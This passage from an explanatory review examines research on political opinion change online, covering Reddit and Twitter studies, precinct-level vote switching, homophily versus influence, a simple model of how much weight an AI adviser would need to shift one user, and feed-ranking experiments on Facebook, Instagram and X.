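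*Brexit Means Brexit* concludes that persuadable users left r/Brexit while entrenched ones remained. Yet its analysis attributes staying to participation rather than to the views people expressed. People who posted more, and who exchanged replies with more users, were more likely to return in the next period. About half of those who had interacted with one of the forum's most prolific members returned, compared with about a third of those who had not, though people who post more are also more likely to encounter prolific members.

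People who had taken part in at least one very one-sided discussion were also more likely to return. This could be another effect of activity rather than a sign of entrenchment, because people who join more discussions are more likely to join a one-sided one.

None of this rules out survivorship bias. Heavy posters may well be harder to persuade than people who comment once and leave, as the Erie County interviews suggest. But a record of posts can't confirm this, because it doesn't show what people came to think after they left.

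The 70.5% figure also depends heavily on how the researchers divided the data into periods. The shortest period lasted one week in March 2019, and the longest ran for more than a year, from June 2017 to July 2018. Someone who posted every day of the longest period and then stopped appears in only one period, just like someone who posted a single comment. The final period contains 215,382 posts and comments, according to the study's table, and anyone who joined then had no later period to return in.

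Merging neighbouring periods can only raise the figure, because nobody can appear in more periods after a merger than before, although *Brexit Means Brexit* suggests that longer periods would lower it. It is safe to conclude that most people took part briefly. This finding requires only knowing who posted and when, so it doesn't depend on the study's text classifier, which often mislabelled comments.

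### Staying on the site but falling silent

People who stop posting on r/Brexit may still be reading it. The data don't show which of them have left, but surveys can. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) uses the American National Election Studies, large surveys that represent adult US citizens. Respondents reported whom they had voted for, which social media they used, and how often they visited Twitter (now X) and posted about politics there.

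When Törnberg weighted Twitter users by how often they posted, Democratic voters led Republicans by about 45 points in 2020. By 2024 Republicans had a small lead, a swing of roughly 50 points. Yet the site's users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic. Some Democrats had left, and many others still visited but posted far less.

The two surveys sampled different people, so they can't show how any individual changed. Some of the swing could come from people who voted for Biden in 2020 and Trump in 2024, but Pew found that only 5% of Biden's voters did this. If 5% of Democratic posters had switched, no Republicans had, and everyone had kept posting at the same rate, the Democratic lead would have shrunk by only about seven points. The exact size of the swing is uncertain because it depends on self-reported posting frequency and on how Törnberg converted answers such as "multiple times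 per day" into numbers. Still, switching could explain most of the swing only if switchers were far more common among heavy posters than among voters in general.

The links people shared changed in the same direction. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* found that left-wing and centre-left news sites received 64% of the rated news links on Twitter in 2020 and 44% in 2024. Among users active in both years, as the previous section reported, 3.8% of those on the left moved right and 12.6% of those on the right moved left. Those rates would have produced net movement to the right only if left-leaning users outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than three to one, and even then the movement would have been small.

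Many of the missing left-leaning users may have gone to Bluesky, a newer and similar site. The combined political make-up of Twitter and Bluesky users in 2024 looks much like that of Twitter users in 2020. The news sites that drew the most attention on Twitter in 2020 also resemble those on Bluesky in 2024 more closely than those on Twitter in 2024. The study didn't follow anyone from one site to the other, so this evidence is only suggestive.

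Withdrawal can also change the tone of a debate. Törnberg measured affective polarisation, or dislike of the opposing party's supporters, as the difference in how warmly people said they felt towards each party. This is only an approximation, because it measures feelings about the parties rather than their supporters. In both 2020 and 2024, people with the largest difference posted most about politics. Posting fell in every group between those years, but it became more concentrated among the most polarised, especially on Twitter. Part of this change came from calmer people no longer posting, which a reader could easily mistake for Americans becoming angrier.

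### Basic income and change within groups

One study of Reddit seems to show the opposite pattern, with opinion changing among existing users. *Capturing Dynamics in Online Public Discourse* (Kim, Veselovsky and Anderson, 2025) examined 1.22 million comments about universal basic income, a proposal to pay every citizen a regular sum with no conditions. The comments came from 340,000 users and date from January 2014 to June 2022. A language model scored each comment as 1 if it supported the idea, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it was opposed. Supporters outnumbered opponents throughout, but the average score fell from mid-2016 until early 2019 and then rose again.

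Kim and colleagues sorted users into cohorts by the year of their first comment anywhere on Reddit. The overall average stance in any three-month period is the average of the cohorts' stances, weighted by each cohort's share of the comments. This let them construct two hypothetical histories, one in which each cohort's stance changed as it really had but its share of the comments stayed fixed, and one in which only the shares changed.

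The history with changing stances had a correlation of 0.994 with the real average and missed it by about 0.005 points in a typical quarter. The history with changing shares had a correlation of 0.791 and missed by about 0.05 points. Kim and colleagues concluded that stance change within cohorts best explained the overall shift. Newer cohorts were more negative about basic income than older ones, but their arrival explained much less of the shift.

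This shift could have happened without any existing user changing their mind, because the study followed cohorts, and the people commenting in a cohort can change from one year to the next. Suppose 30 supporters and 30 opponents from the 2013 cohort comment one year, giving an average of 0. The next year, 60 supporters and 20 opponents comment, and the average rises to 0.5 even if nobody in the cohort has changed their mind.

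Something like this may well have happened in 2019, when Andrew Yang was running for president on a promise of basic income. r/YangForPresidentHQ became one of the ten subreddits with the most comments on the subject. Any Yang supporters who had joined Reddit years earlier would have raised the average of an old cohort simply by joining the discussion. The average user in the data wrote fewer than four comments on basic income in eight and a half years, so one set of commenters could easily have replaced another.

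The method is also biased towards finding change within groups. If the researchers had sorted users by month of birth, nearly all of the change would have appeared within the 12 groups, even if it had come entirely from new supporters, because supporters are born in every month. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis with comments grouped by subtopic, by the political leaning of the subreddit and by how affluent its users seemed to be. Each time, change within groups fitted the data far better than change in the groups' sizes. We would expect this result if opinion had shifted everywhere at once, but also if none of these groupings separated the people who had started commenting from those who had stopped.

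The model's labels were less of a problem. The model agreed with a human reader on only 61% of a sample of 95 comments, but most of its errors involved the neutral category, and it confused support with opposition in six comments.

### Why the Reddit studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies classify people. Someone who joined Reddit in 2012 and first discussed politics in 2016 is a new user in the study of polarisation but part of an old cohort in the study of basic income. Their entry into political discussion therefore counts as an arrival in the first study and as change within a cohort in the second.

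| What the user does | How it counts for Waller and Anderson | How it counts for Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Joins Reddit in 2016 and discusses politics and basic income at once | New user | Change in the mix of cohorts |
| Joined in 2012, first discusses politics and basic income in 2016 | New user | Change within the 2012 cohort |
| Has discussed politics since 2012, changes her mind about basic income | No effect unless she changes forums | Change within the 2012 cohort |
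| Has discussed politics since 2012, moves to a more extreme forum | Change among existing users | No effect unless her comments on basic income change |

The studies also measured different things. People can change their view of a policy much more easily than they can leave the forums where they feel at home. Basic income was also a fairly new idea that many people had probably not considered, and the pandemic, when governments sent money to large numbers of people, gave them a reason to think about it. It is therefore quite plausible that people really changed their minds about basic income, and perhaps more likely than that they switched parties. Confirming this would require a study that followed individual users.

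The two studies' results are closer than they first appear. Existing users produced almost half the rise in polarisation in 2016, and cohorts of every age moved together in both studies. Neither study shows how much of that shared movement came from people changing their views and how much from different members speaking up.

### Switching and turnout in elections

Elections make the comparison simpler, because each person has at most one vote. In a contest between parties A and B, the change in B's lead from one election to the next equals:

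- twice the number of voters who switch from A to B, minus twice the number who switch from B to A,
- plus B's additional voters who did not vote last time, minus A's,
- plus A's former voters who stay at home, minus B's.

A party 20 votes behind can draw level by converting ten of its opponent's voters or by mobilising 20 people who would otherwise stay at home.

Hill and colleagues compared about 27,000 precincts in six states to separate switching from turnout in the American presidential elections of 2012 and 2016. They reasoned that without switching, a precinct where exactly the same people voted both times should have had the same result both times. But results changed about as much in precincts with stable electorates as in those where many voters had come or gone.

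They then estimated how much the Republican lead changed with each type of voter who appeared or disappeared, such as newly registered Democrats or Republicans who stopped voting. This gave them the effect of changes in who voted. To estimate the effect of switching, they used the same model to predict how the lead would have changed in each precinct if nobody had appeared or disappeared.

The table shows their estimates for the average precinct in each state, in votes. A positive number means a gain for the Republicans. The last column is a rough calculation from their figures. It halves the switching effect, because each switcher counts twice, and divides the result by the votes cast for the two main candidates in 2016.

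| State | Change in Republican lead | Due to who voted | Due to switching | Net switchers to the Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | +37 | +12 | +26 | 0.8% |
| Georgia | −49 | −160 | +111 | 3.8% |
| Michigan | +101 | −102 | +203 | 10% |
| Nevada | +26 | +20 | +6 | 0.5% |
| Ohio | +67 | −29 | +96 | 8.3% |
| Pennsylvania | +40 | −10 | +50 | 3.9% |

Switching helped Trump in all six states, while changes in who voted helped Hillary Clinton, the Democratic candidate, in four of them. In Georgia, Trump gained a good deal from switchers but still did worse than the previous Republican candidate, because changes in who voted helped the Democrats more. Anyone looking only at the result would have concluded that Georgians were turning against the Republicans.

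Michigan's figure, a net 10% of voters moving in one direction, is hard to believe. It is far more than surveys usually find, and the total number of switchers would have to be higher still, since some people must have switched the other way. Michigan and Ohio don't register voters by party, so Hill and colleagues had to infer party loyalty from the primaries people had voted in, and many people don't vote in primaries. If these records miss some of the effect of turnout, the estimate of switching can wrongly include it. Pennsylvania does register voters by party, and its 3.9% is more believable.

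Florida's estimates are also uncertain because they depend on the method used. When Hill and colleagues gave less weight to unusual precincts, the 12-vote Republican gain from changes in who voted became a one-vote gain for Clinton. Switching was the larger factor under both methods. In most of these states, both effects were much larger than the usual estimates for canvassing or television advertising, so a single campaign contact is unlikely to explain why so many people switched.

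### When a few switchers decide the result

In a two-party election, a net movement of 2% of voters from the leading party to the other overturns any lead smaller than four points. The effect of switching depends on how one-sided it is. If 5% of voters switch each way, the result stays the same, but a much smaller group can change it if nearly all of them switch in the same direction. Of the few Twitter users who changed sides on vaccines in 2020, about nine in ten turned against vaccines.

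A small amount of switching can matter a lot in a close race, as it did in Pennsylvania. In 2012 the average precinct in the study gave the Democrats 327 votes and the Republicans 286, a lead of 41. Hill and colleagues estimate that changes in who voted in 2016 would have increased that lead to 51, but that switching reduced it by 50, leaving Clinton with 319 votes and Trump with 318. Because each switch between the parties changes the margin by two votes, this took a net movement of only about 25 people out of more than 600.

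The same 25 people would make much less difference on a forum. If each of them switched from writing ten posts a month for one side to writing ten for the other, the gap between the two sides would change by 500 posts a month. One member who had been writing 500 posts a month could have the same effect by stopping.

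## Why like-minded networks do not by themselves show influence

Researchers seldom see people change sides online, and they often find that people there deal mainly with others who agree with them. These findings don't by themselves show that like-minded friends keep one another loyal, since people may have chosen those friends because they already agreed. In that case, the friends needn't have affected their opinions.

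The difference matters for predictions about AI because a system that changes whose posts people read could change their opinions if contacts shape opinions. If people mostly choose contacts to suit the opinions they already hold, the system might change only who their contacts are.

### Measuring like-mindedness

Graells-Garrido, Lalmas and Baeza-Yates (2015), in *Finding Intermediary Topics Between People of Opposing Views*, measured homophily in the Twitter debate about abortion in Chile, where it was then illegal. They collected 367,512 political tweets that 57,566 Chilean accounts posted in July and August 2013. They started with users who had used the slogans and hashtags of only one side, 1,934 of them pro-choice and 338 pro-life. Then they compared every user's vocabulary with that of the two groups and assigned each user to the closer one, which made 54.98% of users pro-choice and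 45.02% pro-life.

The researchers counted a two-way interaction when one user mentioned or retweeted another and the other replied. Pro-choice users had 76.45% of their two-way interactions with their own side. If users had ignored one another's stance, the figure would have been about 54.98%, the pro-choice share of the population.

An index named after the sociologist James Coleman expresses the excess over chance as a fraction of the largest excess possible:

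(observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share) = (0.7645 − 0.5498) / (1 − 0.5498) = 0.48

A value of 0 means that people interact with their own side as often as they would by chance, and 1 means that they interact only with their own side. A value of 0.48 would result if pro-choice users reserved 48% of their interactions for their own side and chose partners for the rest at random.

Pro-life users had a slightly lower share of same-side interactions, at 74.24%. But they were the smaller group, so the share expected by chance was only 45.02%, and their index was higher, at 0.53.

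Both values depend on rough stance labels. About 85% of the users had not tweeted about abortion during the period, so their labels are based on how they wrote about other subjects. The vocabulary comparison also included retweets. Someone who retweets pro-choice accounts adds their words to her own record, so the method is more likely to label her pro-choice, and some of those retweets also count as interactions. This would exaggerate homophily. Random labelling mistakes would understate it, because they put people in the wrong camp regardless of whom they talk to.

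Another common measure, the E-I index, subtracts the number of ties inside a group from the number that cross its boundary, then divides by the total. It runs from −1, when every tie is internal, to +1, when every tie crosses the boundary. In *Are we always in strife?*, Nasim, Weber and colleagues (2022) found a value of −0.84 among Australians who had used either the "vote yes" or the "vote no" hashtag during the 2017 postal survey on same-sex marriage, so about 92% of the follow links stayed within a camp. The index doesn't correct for group size, so a large majority can score close to −1 without preferring its own members. Here the camps were of similar size, and only about half of the links would have stayed within a camp by chance.

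### Selection, influence and shared circumstances

Suppose two Chilean users, Ana and Bea, follow each other and both post in favour of legal abortion. They may have followed each other because they already agreed, which is selection. Bea may have persuaded Ana, which is influence. Or the same event, such as the July 2013 protest for legal abortion, may have persuaded them both, in which case they would have agreed even if they had never met. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this last possibility environmental confounding.

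Selection can produce a like-minded network even when nobody prefers like-minded company. In a town where nearly everyone is conservative, most people's friends will be conservative, whether or not they look for that in a friend. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026), a review of the field, treats limited opportunity as a separate cause of uniform networks. A platform that recommends similar accounts would limit people's opportunities in much the same way.

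Shalizi and Thomas (2010) illustrate the problem in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* with a question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian, the child being asked, might jump because Joey inspires him. He might also jump because the two became friends through a love of jumping off bridges, because they met through a love of roller coasters and both enjoy danger, or because the bridge is collapsing. Both boys jump in every case, but holding Joey back would stop Ian only if Joey's example was the reason.

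### Why watching people over time doesn't settle it

If Bea posts in favour of legal abortion in June and her friend Ana adopts that view in July, the order of events isn't enough to establish that Bea influenced Ana, as Shalizi and Thomas show. Suppose something that nobody has measured, such as how religious people are, affects both whom they befriend and what they post. We can then guess how religious Bea is from her June post and, because friends tend to be alike, how religious Ana is. That helps us predict what Ana will post in July, even if she never reads Bea's post.

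An invented example shows how large this false effect can be. Half the population is secular and half is religious, friends are always of the same kind, and nobody influences anybody else. Each month a secular person has a 90% chance of posting in favour of legal abortion and a 10% chance of posting against it, and for a religious person the chances are reversed.

When Ana and Bea both posted in favour in June, both are almost certainly secular, and Ana has an 89% chance of posting in favour again in July. When Ana posted in favour but Bea posted against, the two friends are equally likely to be secular or religious, and Ana's chance falls to 50%. Having a friend who disagrees therefore seems to raise Ana's chance of changing sides from 11% to 50%, even though friends have no effect in this example. Comparing people who took the same side in June doesn't remove the error, because one month's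 post is only a rough guide to a settled disposition.

Shalizi and Thomas prove that when an unmeasured trait affects both friendships and behaviour, processes with different amounts of influence can produce exactly the same data. Collecting more data of the same kind therefore won't separate influence from selection. To do that, researchers must measure the traits that drive either the friendships or the behaviour, or make strong assumptions about how the process works. One team matched users of a messaging service on 46 characteristics before estimating influence. Shalizi and Thomas call the effort sophisticated but point out that a trait missing from the list could still account for some of the result.

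Shalizi and Thomas also examine a test that relies on one-sided friendships. If Ana names Bea as a friend but Bea doesn't name Ana, influence should run mainly from Bea to Ana, while selection might seem to affect both directions equally. They simulated a network with selection but no influence, and the test still showed a difference between the two directions. This may be because people named as friends differ from the people who name them.

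Influence can also be mistaken for the effect of a shared trait. If friends tend to share a trait and copy each other's choices, the trait can come to predict those choices even if it has no effect on them. A researcher might then attribute a division of opinion to religion, for example, when influence caused it. The proof is therefore not evidence that influence is weak.

In *Linking the Dynamics of User Stance to the Structure of Online Discussions*, Largeron, Mardale and Rizoiu (2021) divided several years of comments on r/Brexit into 15 periods and tried to predict each user's stance in the next period. The mix of stances in the discussions a user had joined predicted that stance better than the user's own words did. The researchers take this as a sign that discussions influence opinions. But people choose which discussions to join, and their choice probably reveals leanings that a crude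 reading of their words would miss. The same result would appear even if the discussions had changed nobody's mind.

Models that follow friendships and behaviour together can better separate influence from selection, but they rely on stronger assumptions. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* describes studies of school pupils' friendships and the programmes they watched. In one, the estimated influence of friends shrank once the model allowed for selection and for pupils who named the same programmes. In another, of 336 pupils, friends' influence on television and YouTube viewing remained after similar adjustments. According to the review, pupils in established year groups may have chosen their friends before the research began, in which case the data would miss much of the selection.

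### Assigning contacts at random

An experimenter can avoid these problems by deciding at random who meets whom. Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment*, set up accounts that looked like those of ordinary people and supported either the Democrats or the Republicans. They randomly assigned 842 Twitter users to these accounts, had each account follow its assigned users, and checked who followed back.

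Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account that shared their party as one that supported the other party. The difference was 9.3 percentage points, which implies rates of roughly 14% and 5%. Democrats and Republicans showed the same preference. Because the account that followed each user was chosen at random, neither earlier friendships nor Twitter's recommendations can explain the gap.

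A preference of this size could produce a good deal of homophily without any influence. Suppose equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans follow a user who follows back 14% of those on her own side and 5% of those on the other. About 74% of her new two-way ties will be with her own side, and Coleman's index will be 0.47, almost the same as for pro-choice users in Chile. The close match is partly luck, since the country, the issue and the type of tie all differ, but selection alone could account for a figure like Chile's.

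The experiment concerns strangers, and its users were a small, politically active group who had all retweeted either Fox News or the liberal channel MSNBC. It was much smaller than planned because after two days Twitter stopped the accounts from following more people. The accounts also retweeted political posts as well as naming a party, so users may have wanted the posts more than a connection to someone who shared their party.

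In *Psychological Underpinnings of Partisan Bias in Tie Formation on Social Media*, Mosleh, Martel and Rand (2024) ran an experiment with 3,013 users to separate a preference for like-minded people from a preference for like-minded posts. Some accounts looked human and others were openly bots. Both kinds retweeted the same sort of news, and people in a separate test expected them to be equally informative. Users were more likely to follow back an account from their own party than one from the other party, by 17.9 percentage points when the account looked human and 4.7 when it was a bot. Most of the preference therefore seems to be for like-minded people, with a smaller part for like-minded posts. Compared with a neutral account, users favoured their own party about as much as they avoided the other party.

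People also shape their networks by blocking others. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* (Martel, Mosleh and colleagues, 2024) reports two further experiments that recorded which users blocked accounts that had followed them. In the first, users were 12 times as likely to block an account from the other party as one from their own, a difference of 5.7 percentage points. In the second, they were about four times as likely to block an account from the other party as a neutral one. Democrats blocked opponents more often than Republicans did, possibly because of what the Republican accounts had retweeted.

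These experiments show that selection is real and fairly strong, but they didn't measure whether anyone's opinions changed. Random assignment can also test that. TheScienceBreaker's *College roommates influence each other's political ideology* describes a study of more than 1,600 first-year students at two American universities that had assigned roommates more or less at random. Students with a more conservative roommate became a little more conservative over the year, and those with a more liberal roommate became a little more liberal. Sharing a building and a campus can't explain why the change in a student's views depended on what the roommate had believed beforehand.

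People therefore influence each other even when they didn't choose each other, though the effect in this study was small. Only 24% of students changed the label they gave their politics during the year, and most of those changes were minor. A student who went from "far left" to "liberal", for example, would still be on the same side. Living with someone for a year also involves far more contact than most people have with an account they follow.

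### How closed are echo chambers?

*A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 129 studies and found that the results depend heavily on the method. Studies that measure homophily in online networks tend to find echo chambers, while those that examine what people come across in all the media they use, often through surveys, tend not to.

Both results can be right. A retweet usually endorses a post, so a map of retweets mostly shows whom people agree with. It leaves out the hostile replies, television programmes and conversations with colleagues through which people meet other views. Surveys cover these sources, but they rely on people remembering what they have seen.

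Replies give a different picture from retweets because people often reply to disagree. Monti, D'Ignazi and colleagues studied replies on r/news, a large forum for current events, in each year from 2016 to 2020 (*Evidence of Demographic rather than Ideological Segregation in News Discussion on Reddit*). They used Waller and Anderson's scores to label between 21,000 and 34,000 active users a year by the other forums where those users posted. Then they compared the number of replies between groups with the number expected by chance.

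On Reddit, left-leaning and right-leaning users replied to each other more than expected, and to their own side less. Users were instead divided by age and income, and tended to reply to people in their own group, even though Reddit doesn't display anyone's age or income. This pattern persisted after the researchers allowed for different groups' interest in different news topics. People may recognise a similar outlook or way of writing without knowing the other person's age or income.

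The labels are approximate, since an "older" user here is one who posts in forums that older people favour. Replies across party lines may also be insults, which expose people to opponents without giving them much reason to reconsider. Still, people on r/news don't seem to hear only their own side.

In *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) found some clustering by opinion in replies on another Reddit forum, on American politics. They compared the real network with randomly rewired versions in which each person kept the same number of ties. Users' real contacts spanned a range of opinion about 0.6 standard deviations (SD) narrower than their contacts in the rewired networks. But the average distance between a user's opinion and their contacts' opinions was only about 0.2 SD smaller, so plenty of disagreement remained. They found stronger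 clustering in Twitter networks of who follows whom.

The two Reddit studies also define political opinion differently. Monti and colleagues inferred it from where people post, while Luan and colleagues inferred it from the emotional tone of the posts. People who reply to one another may write in the same tone because they are discussing the same topic, even when they disagree, which would make their opinions look closer than they are.

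The Australian groups look more or less separated depending on which type of tie is measured, even though the people are the same. Nasim and colleagues found that accounts in both camps mostly followed others on their own side. Yet in the run-up to the 2019 election, accounts from the "no" camp mentioned "yes" accounts more often than they mentioned one another. Some of those mentions may have been abuse, but the "no" camp was clearly aware of the other side.

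Many users evidently do see opposing views, at least in replies, which weakens one explanation for why people rarely switch sides, that they never come across the other side. An AI system that only showed them more opposing posts might therefore add little they hadn't already seen and rejected. The experiments on changing people's feeds test this directly.

### A simple model of one user

Even when influence is real, like-minded contacts and a firm starting opinion can prevent it from moving someone across the line. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model in 1990 that makes it possible to work out how much pressure a switch would take. Researchers still use it, for instance in *Countering Election Sway* (2025), which applies it to attempts to influence elections. For a single user, the model is:

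new opinion = a × starting opinion + (1 − a) × contacts' average opinion

Opinions run from −1 to +1, and the sign shows which side a person is on. The user gives her starting opinion a weight a, between 0 and 1. The remaining 1 − a is her social weight, which she divides among her contacts.

A user with a = 0.3 starts at +1. Eight of her ten contacts are at +1 and two are at −1, so their average is +0.6. Her new opinion is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = +0.72, which is less certain but still firmly on the same side. If her contacts stay where they are, repeating the calculation gives +0.72 every time, because it always gives her starting opinion the same weight.

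Now add an AI adviser that always argues for −1 and takes a share w of her social weight, leaving her contacts the rest. Her opinion becomes:

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × [(1 − w) × 0.6 − w] = 0.72 − 1.12w

This reaches zero when w is about 0.64, so the adviser would need more than about 64% of her social weight to move her to the other side. If her ten friends count equally, that is more than 18 times the weight of one friend.

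That 64% is an illustration of how the model behaves. It isn't an estimate for any real person or AI system, and it changes a good deal with the starting numbers:

| Weight on starting opinion | Starting opinion | Contacts on her side | Opinion without the adviser | Social weight the adviser needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +1 | 8 of 10 | +0.72 | 64% |
| 0.3 | +1 | 5 of 10 | +0.30 | 43% |
| 0.3 | +0.2 | 8 of 10 | +0.48 | 43% |
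| 0.1 | +1 | 8 of 10 | +0.64 | 44% |
| 0.6 | +1 | 8 of 10 | +0.84 | Cannot change her side |

The result also depends on several of the model's assumptions. The model assumes that people's contacts influence them, so it can't be evidence of that influence. It treats an opinion as an average of other opinions, so a single good argument or new fact can't change someone's mind at once. The weights are also fixed, although a user might come to trust an adviser more after it proves useful, or less after it repeatedly disagrees with her.

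Another assumption is that the adviser talks only to her, whereas a popular chatbot would also talk to her friends. Suppose it has the same share of everyone's social weight, and everyone's contacts start with the same eight-to-two split as hers. Her friends then drift towards −1 too, and stop keeping her opinion where it was. Once opinions settle, the adviser needs only about 35% of the social weight to move her opinion to zero. That is still a large share, but it is little more than half of what the adviser would need if it influenced only her.

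Luan and colleagues discuss a rival family of models, called bounded confidence models, in which people ignore opinions too far from their own. In these models, an adviser at −1 might have no effect on a user at +0.72, however often it spoke to her. A milder adviser at +0.2 might be close enough to weaken her support, but it couldn't by itself bring her below zero.

In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, an adviser with only as much weight as one extra friend would lower her opinion from +0.72 to +0.62. A researcher who counted only changes of side would miss this shift, because her opinion is still positive.

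## What happens when the feed is changed

In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, a user's opinion depends partly on the average opinion of her contacts. A ranking system can change the average she sees without adding any arguments, by showing her some contacts' posts every day and others' hardly ever. Researchers have tested the effect by altering the feeds of thousands of real users and then surveying them. The altered feeds sometimes changed people's priorities, their views on events in the news or their feelings about the other party. None of the main experiments found that a feed moved people from one party to the other.

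### From ranking to opinion

The ranking systems that platforms use, also known as recommender systems, mostly favour posts that are likely to attract views, clicks and watch time, according to Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. A simple system would gather candidate posts, use the user's past behaviour to estimate how likely she is to like or reply to each one, and give each post a score:

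score = (weight for likes × chance of a like) + (weight for replies × chance of a reply)

The feed puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. In an invented example, suppose the company gives likes a weight of 1 and replies a weight of 10. A user has a 5% chance of liking a sober news report and a 0.5% chance of replying to it, so the report scores 0.10. She has a 4% chance of liking an activist's angry post and a 3% chance of replying, perhaps to object, so that post scores 0.34 and appears above the report. If replies had a weight of 0, the report would appear first. A company's weights can therefore have a political effect that nobody intended.

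Ranking can affect opinion in several steps. The user sees different posts, some of them from accounts she didn't know. She follows a few of those accounts, and their posts can then reach her even without a recommendation. Over weeks or months, the posts may change what she thinks. But she may also scroll past them, follow nobody new, or read everything and disagree. Most experiments change the ranking and measure opinions at the end, so when opinions don't change, it is hard to know which step failed.

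### Paying people to follow the other side

*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people would soften their views if they saw more of the other side. In late 2017 the researchers surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They then offered a random group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the opposing side, but the users didn't know this when they accepted.

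Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale of policy views (0.11 SD) than Republicans who did not. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which is indistinguishable from no change. On average, then, the offer reinforced Republicans' existing views.

Bail and colleagues also give a much larger figure, 0.60 points, for the just 53 Republicans who could answer every question about the account's posts. They calculated it by attributing the whole group's movement to these people, assuming that the offer had no effect on anyone else. But another 121 Republicans had read at least some of the posts, and if they moved too, 0.60 is too high.

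It's also unclear what the Republicans were reacting to. The accounts they saw belonged mostly to prominent people and organisations, who tend to be more partisan than ordinary voters. Bail and colleagues couldn't rule out that a month of extra political posts from any side would have had the same effect.

A later experiment by the economist Ro'ee Levy, which Stray and colleagues discuss, found an effect in the opposite direction. Levy asked users to subscribe to news organisations from the other side, and their affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. Both results could be right, since Levy's figure concerns feelings about the parties and the Twitter experiment measured views on policy. News reports may also provoke people less than politicians do.

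### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

During the 2020 presidential election, academics ran much larger experiments with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a random group of users a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part over three months, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an account from the lead author's university. People on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content. Their policy views, affective polarisation and political knowledge did not change measurably.

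Figures in Iyer (2023), *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, suggest one reason why the chronological feed didn't change attitudes. It hardly changed the balance between sources that shared participants' politics and sources on the other side. On Facebook's usual feed, 53.7% of what participants saw came from sources on their own side and 20.7% from the other. The shares were 48.1% and 18.7% on the chronological feed, and 51.1% and 19.7% in a companion experiment that removed reshared posts, which didn't change attitudes either. The ratio was 2.6 to 1 in all three cases. Both experiments did alter the feed a good deal in other ways. For example, the chronological feed cut uncivil content on Facebook by almost half.

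Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, changed that balance in an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. For a random group of them, the researchers moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feed for three months. The like-minded share of posts these users saw fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. Neutral sources filled most of the gap, and posts from the other side increased only modestly. The researchers detected no change in eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarisation and how extreme people's views were, and could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on each measure.

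The experiment cut like-minded content by 17.5 percentage points, a large share of the feed, but probably little of that content was political. Only about 7% of what the median American user saw on Facebook was political. If the same was true of the participants, and political posts were cut in the same proportion as other posts, the like-minded political posts removed made up about 1.2% of the feed (7% of 17.5 points). People could also still get political news from television, websites and conversation.

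Clegg (2023), Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the experiments added to evidence that key features of Meta's platforms do not, on their own, cause harmful affective polarisation. *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, by Cunningham, an economist who had worked at Facebook and Twitter, argues that the experiments were too small to settle this. Cunningham puts their effect on affective polarisation below 0.03 SD, compared with a rise of 1.1 SD across the United States over 40 years. But the experiments changed each participant's feed for a few weeks, left that person's friends and family on their usual feeds, and took place after Facebook had cut back partisan content.

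Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments detect. An effect just under 0.03 SD would then be roughly 0.3 to 0.6 SD, or up to about half of the 40-year rise. Cunningham still doubts that social media caused most of the increase, mainly because polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media appeared and because other countries have not seen a similar rise.

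### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Each of these Meta experiments took away something users already had. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people start using an algorithmic feed. In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others from accounts they didn't follow.

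The researchers recruited American users who visited X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them completed surveys at the beginning and end. Before the experiment, 76% used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. About 85% said they had mostly or always done so.

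This created two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on, and among the other 3,759, the effect of turning it off. These are the results at the end:

| | Stayed on chronological | Turned algorithm on | Stayed on algorithmic | Turned algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for Republican priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
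| Thought the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Turning the algorithm on raised the share of people who prioritised issues Republicans emphasise, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. The share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose by 5.5 points, and the share with no positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky rose by 7.4 points. Some differences don't match the table exactly because of rounding. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of the three. Neither change significantly affected party identity or affective polarisation.

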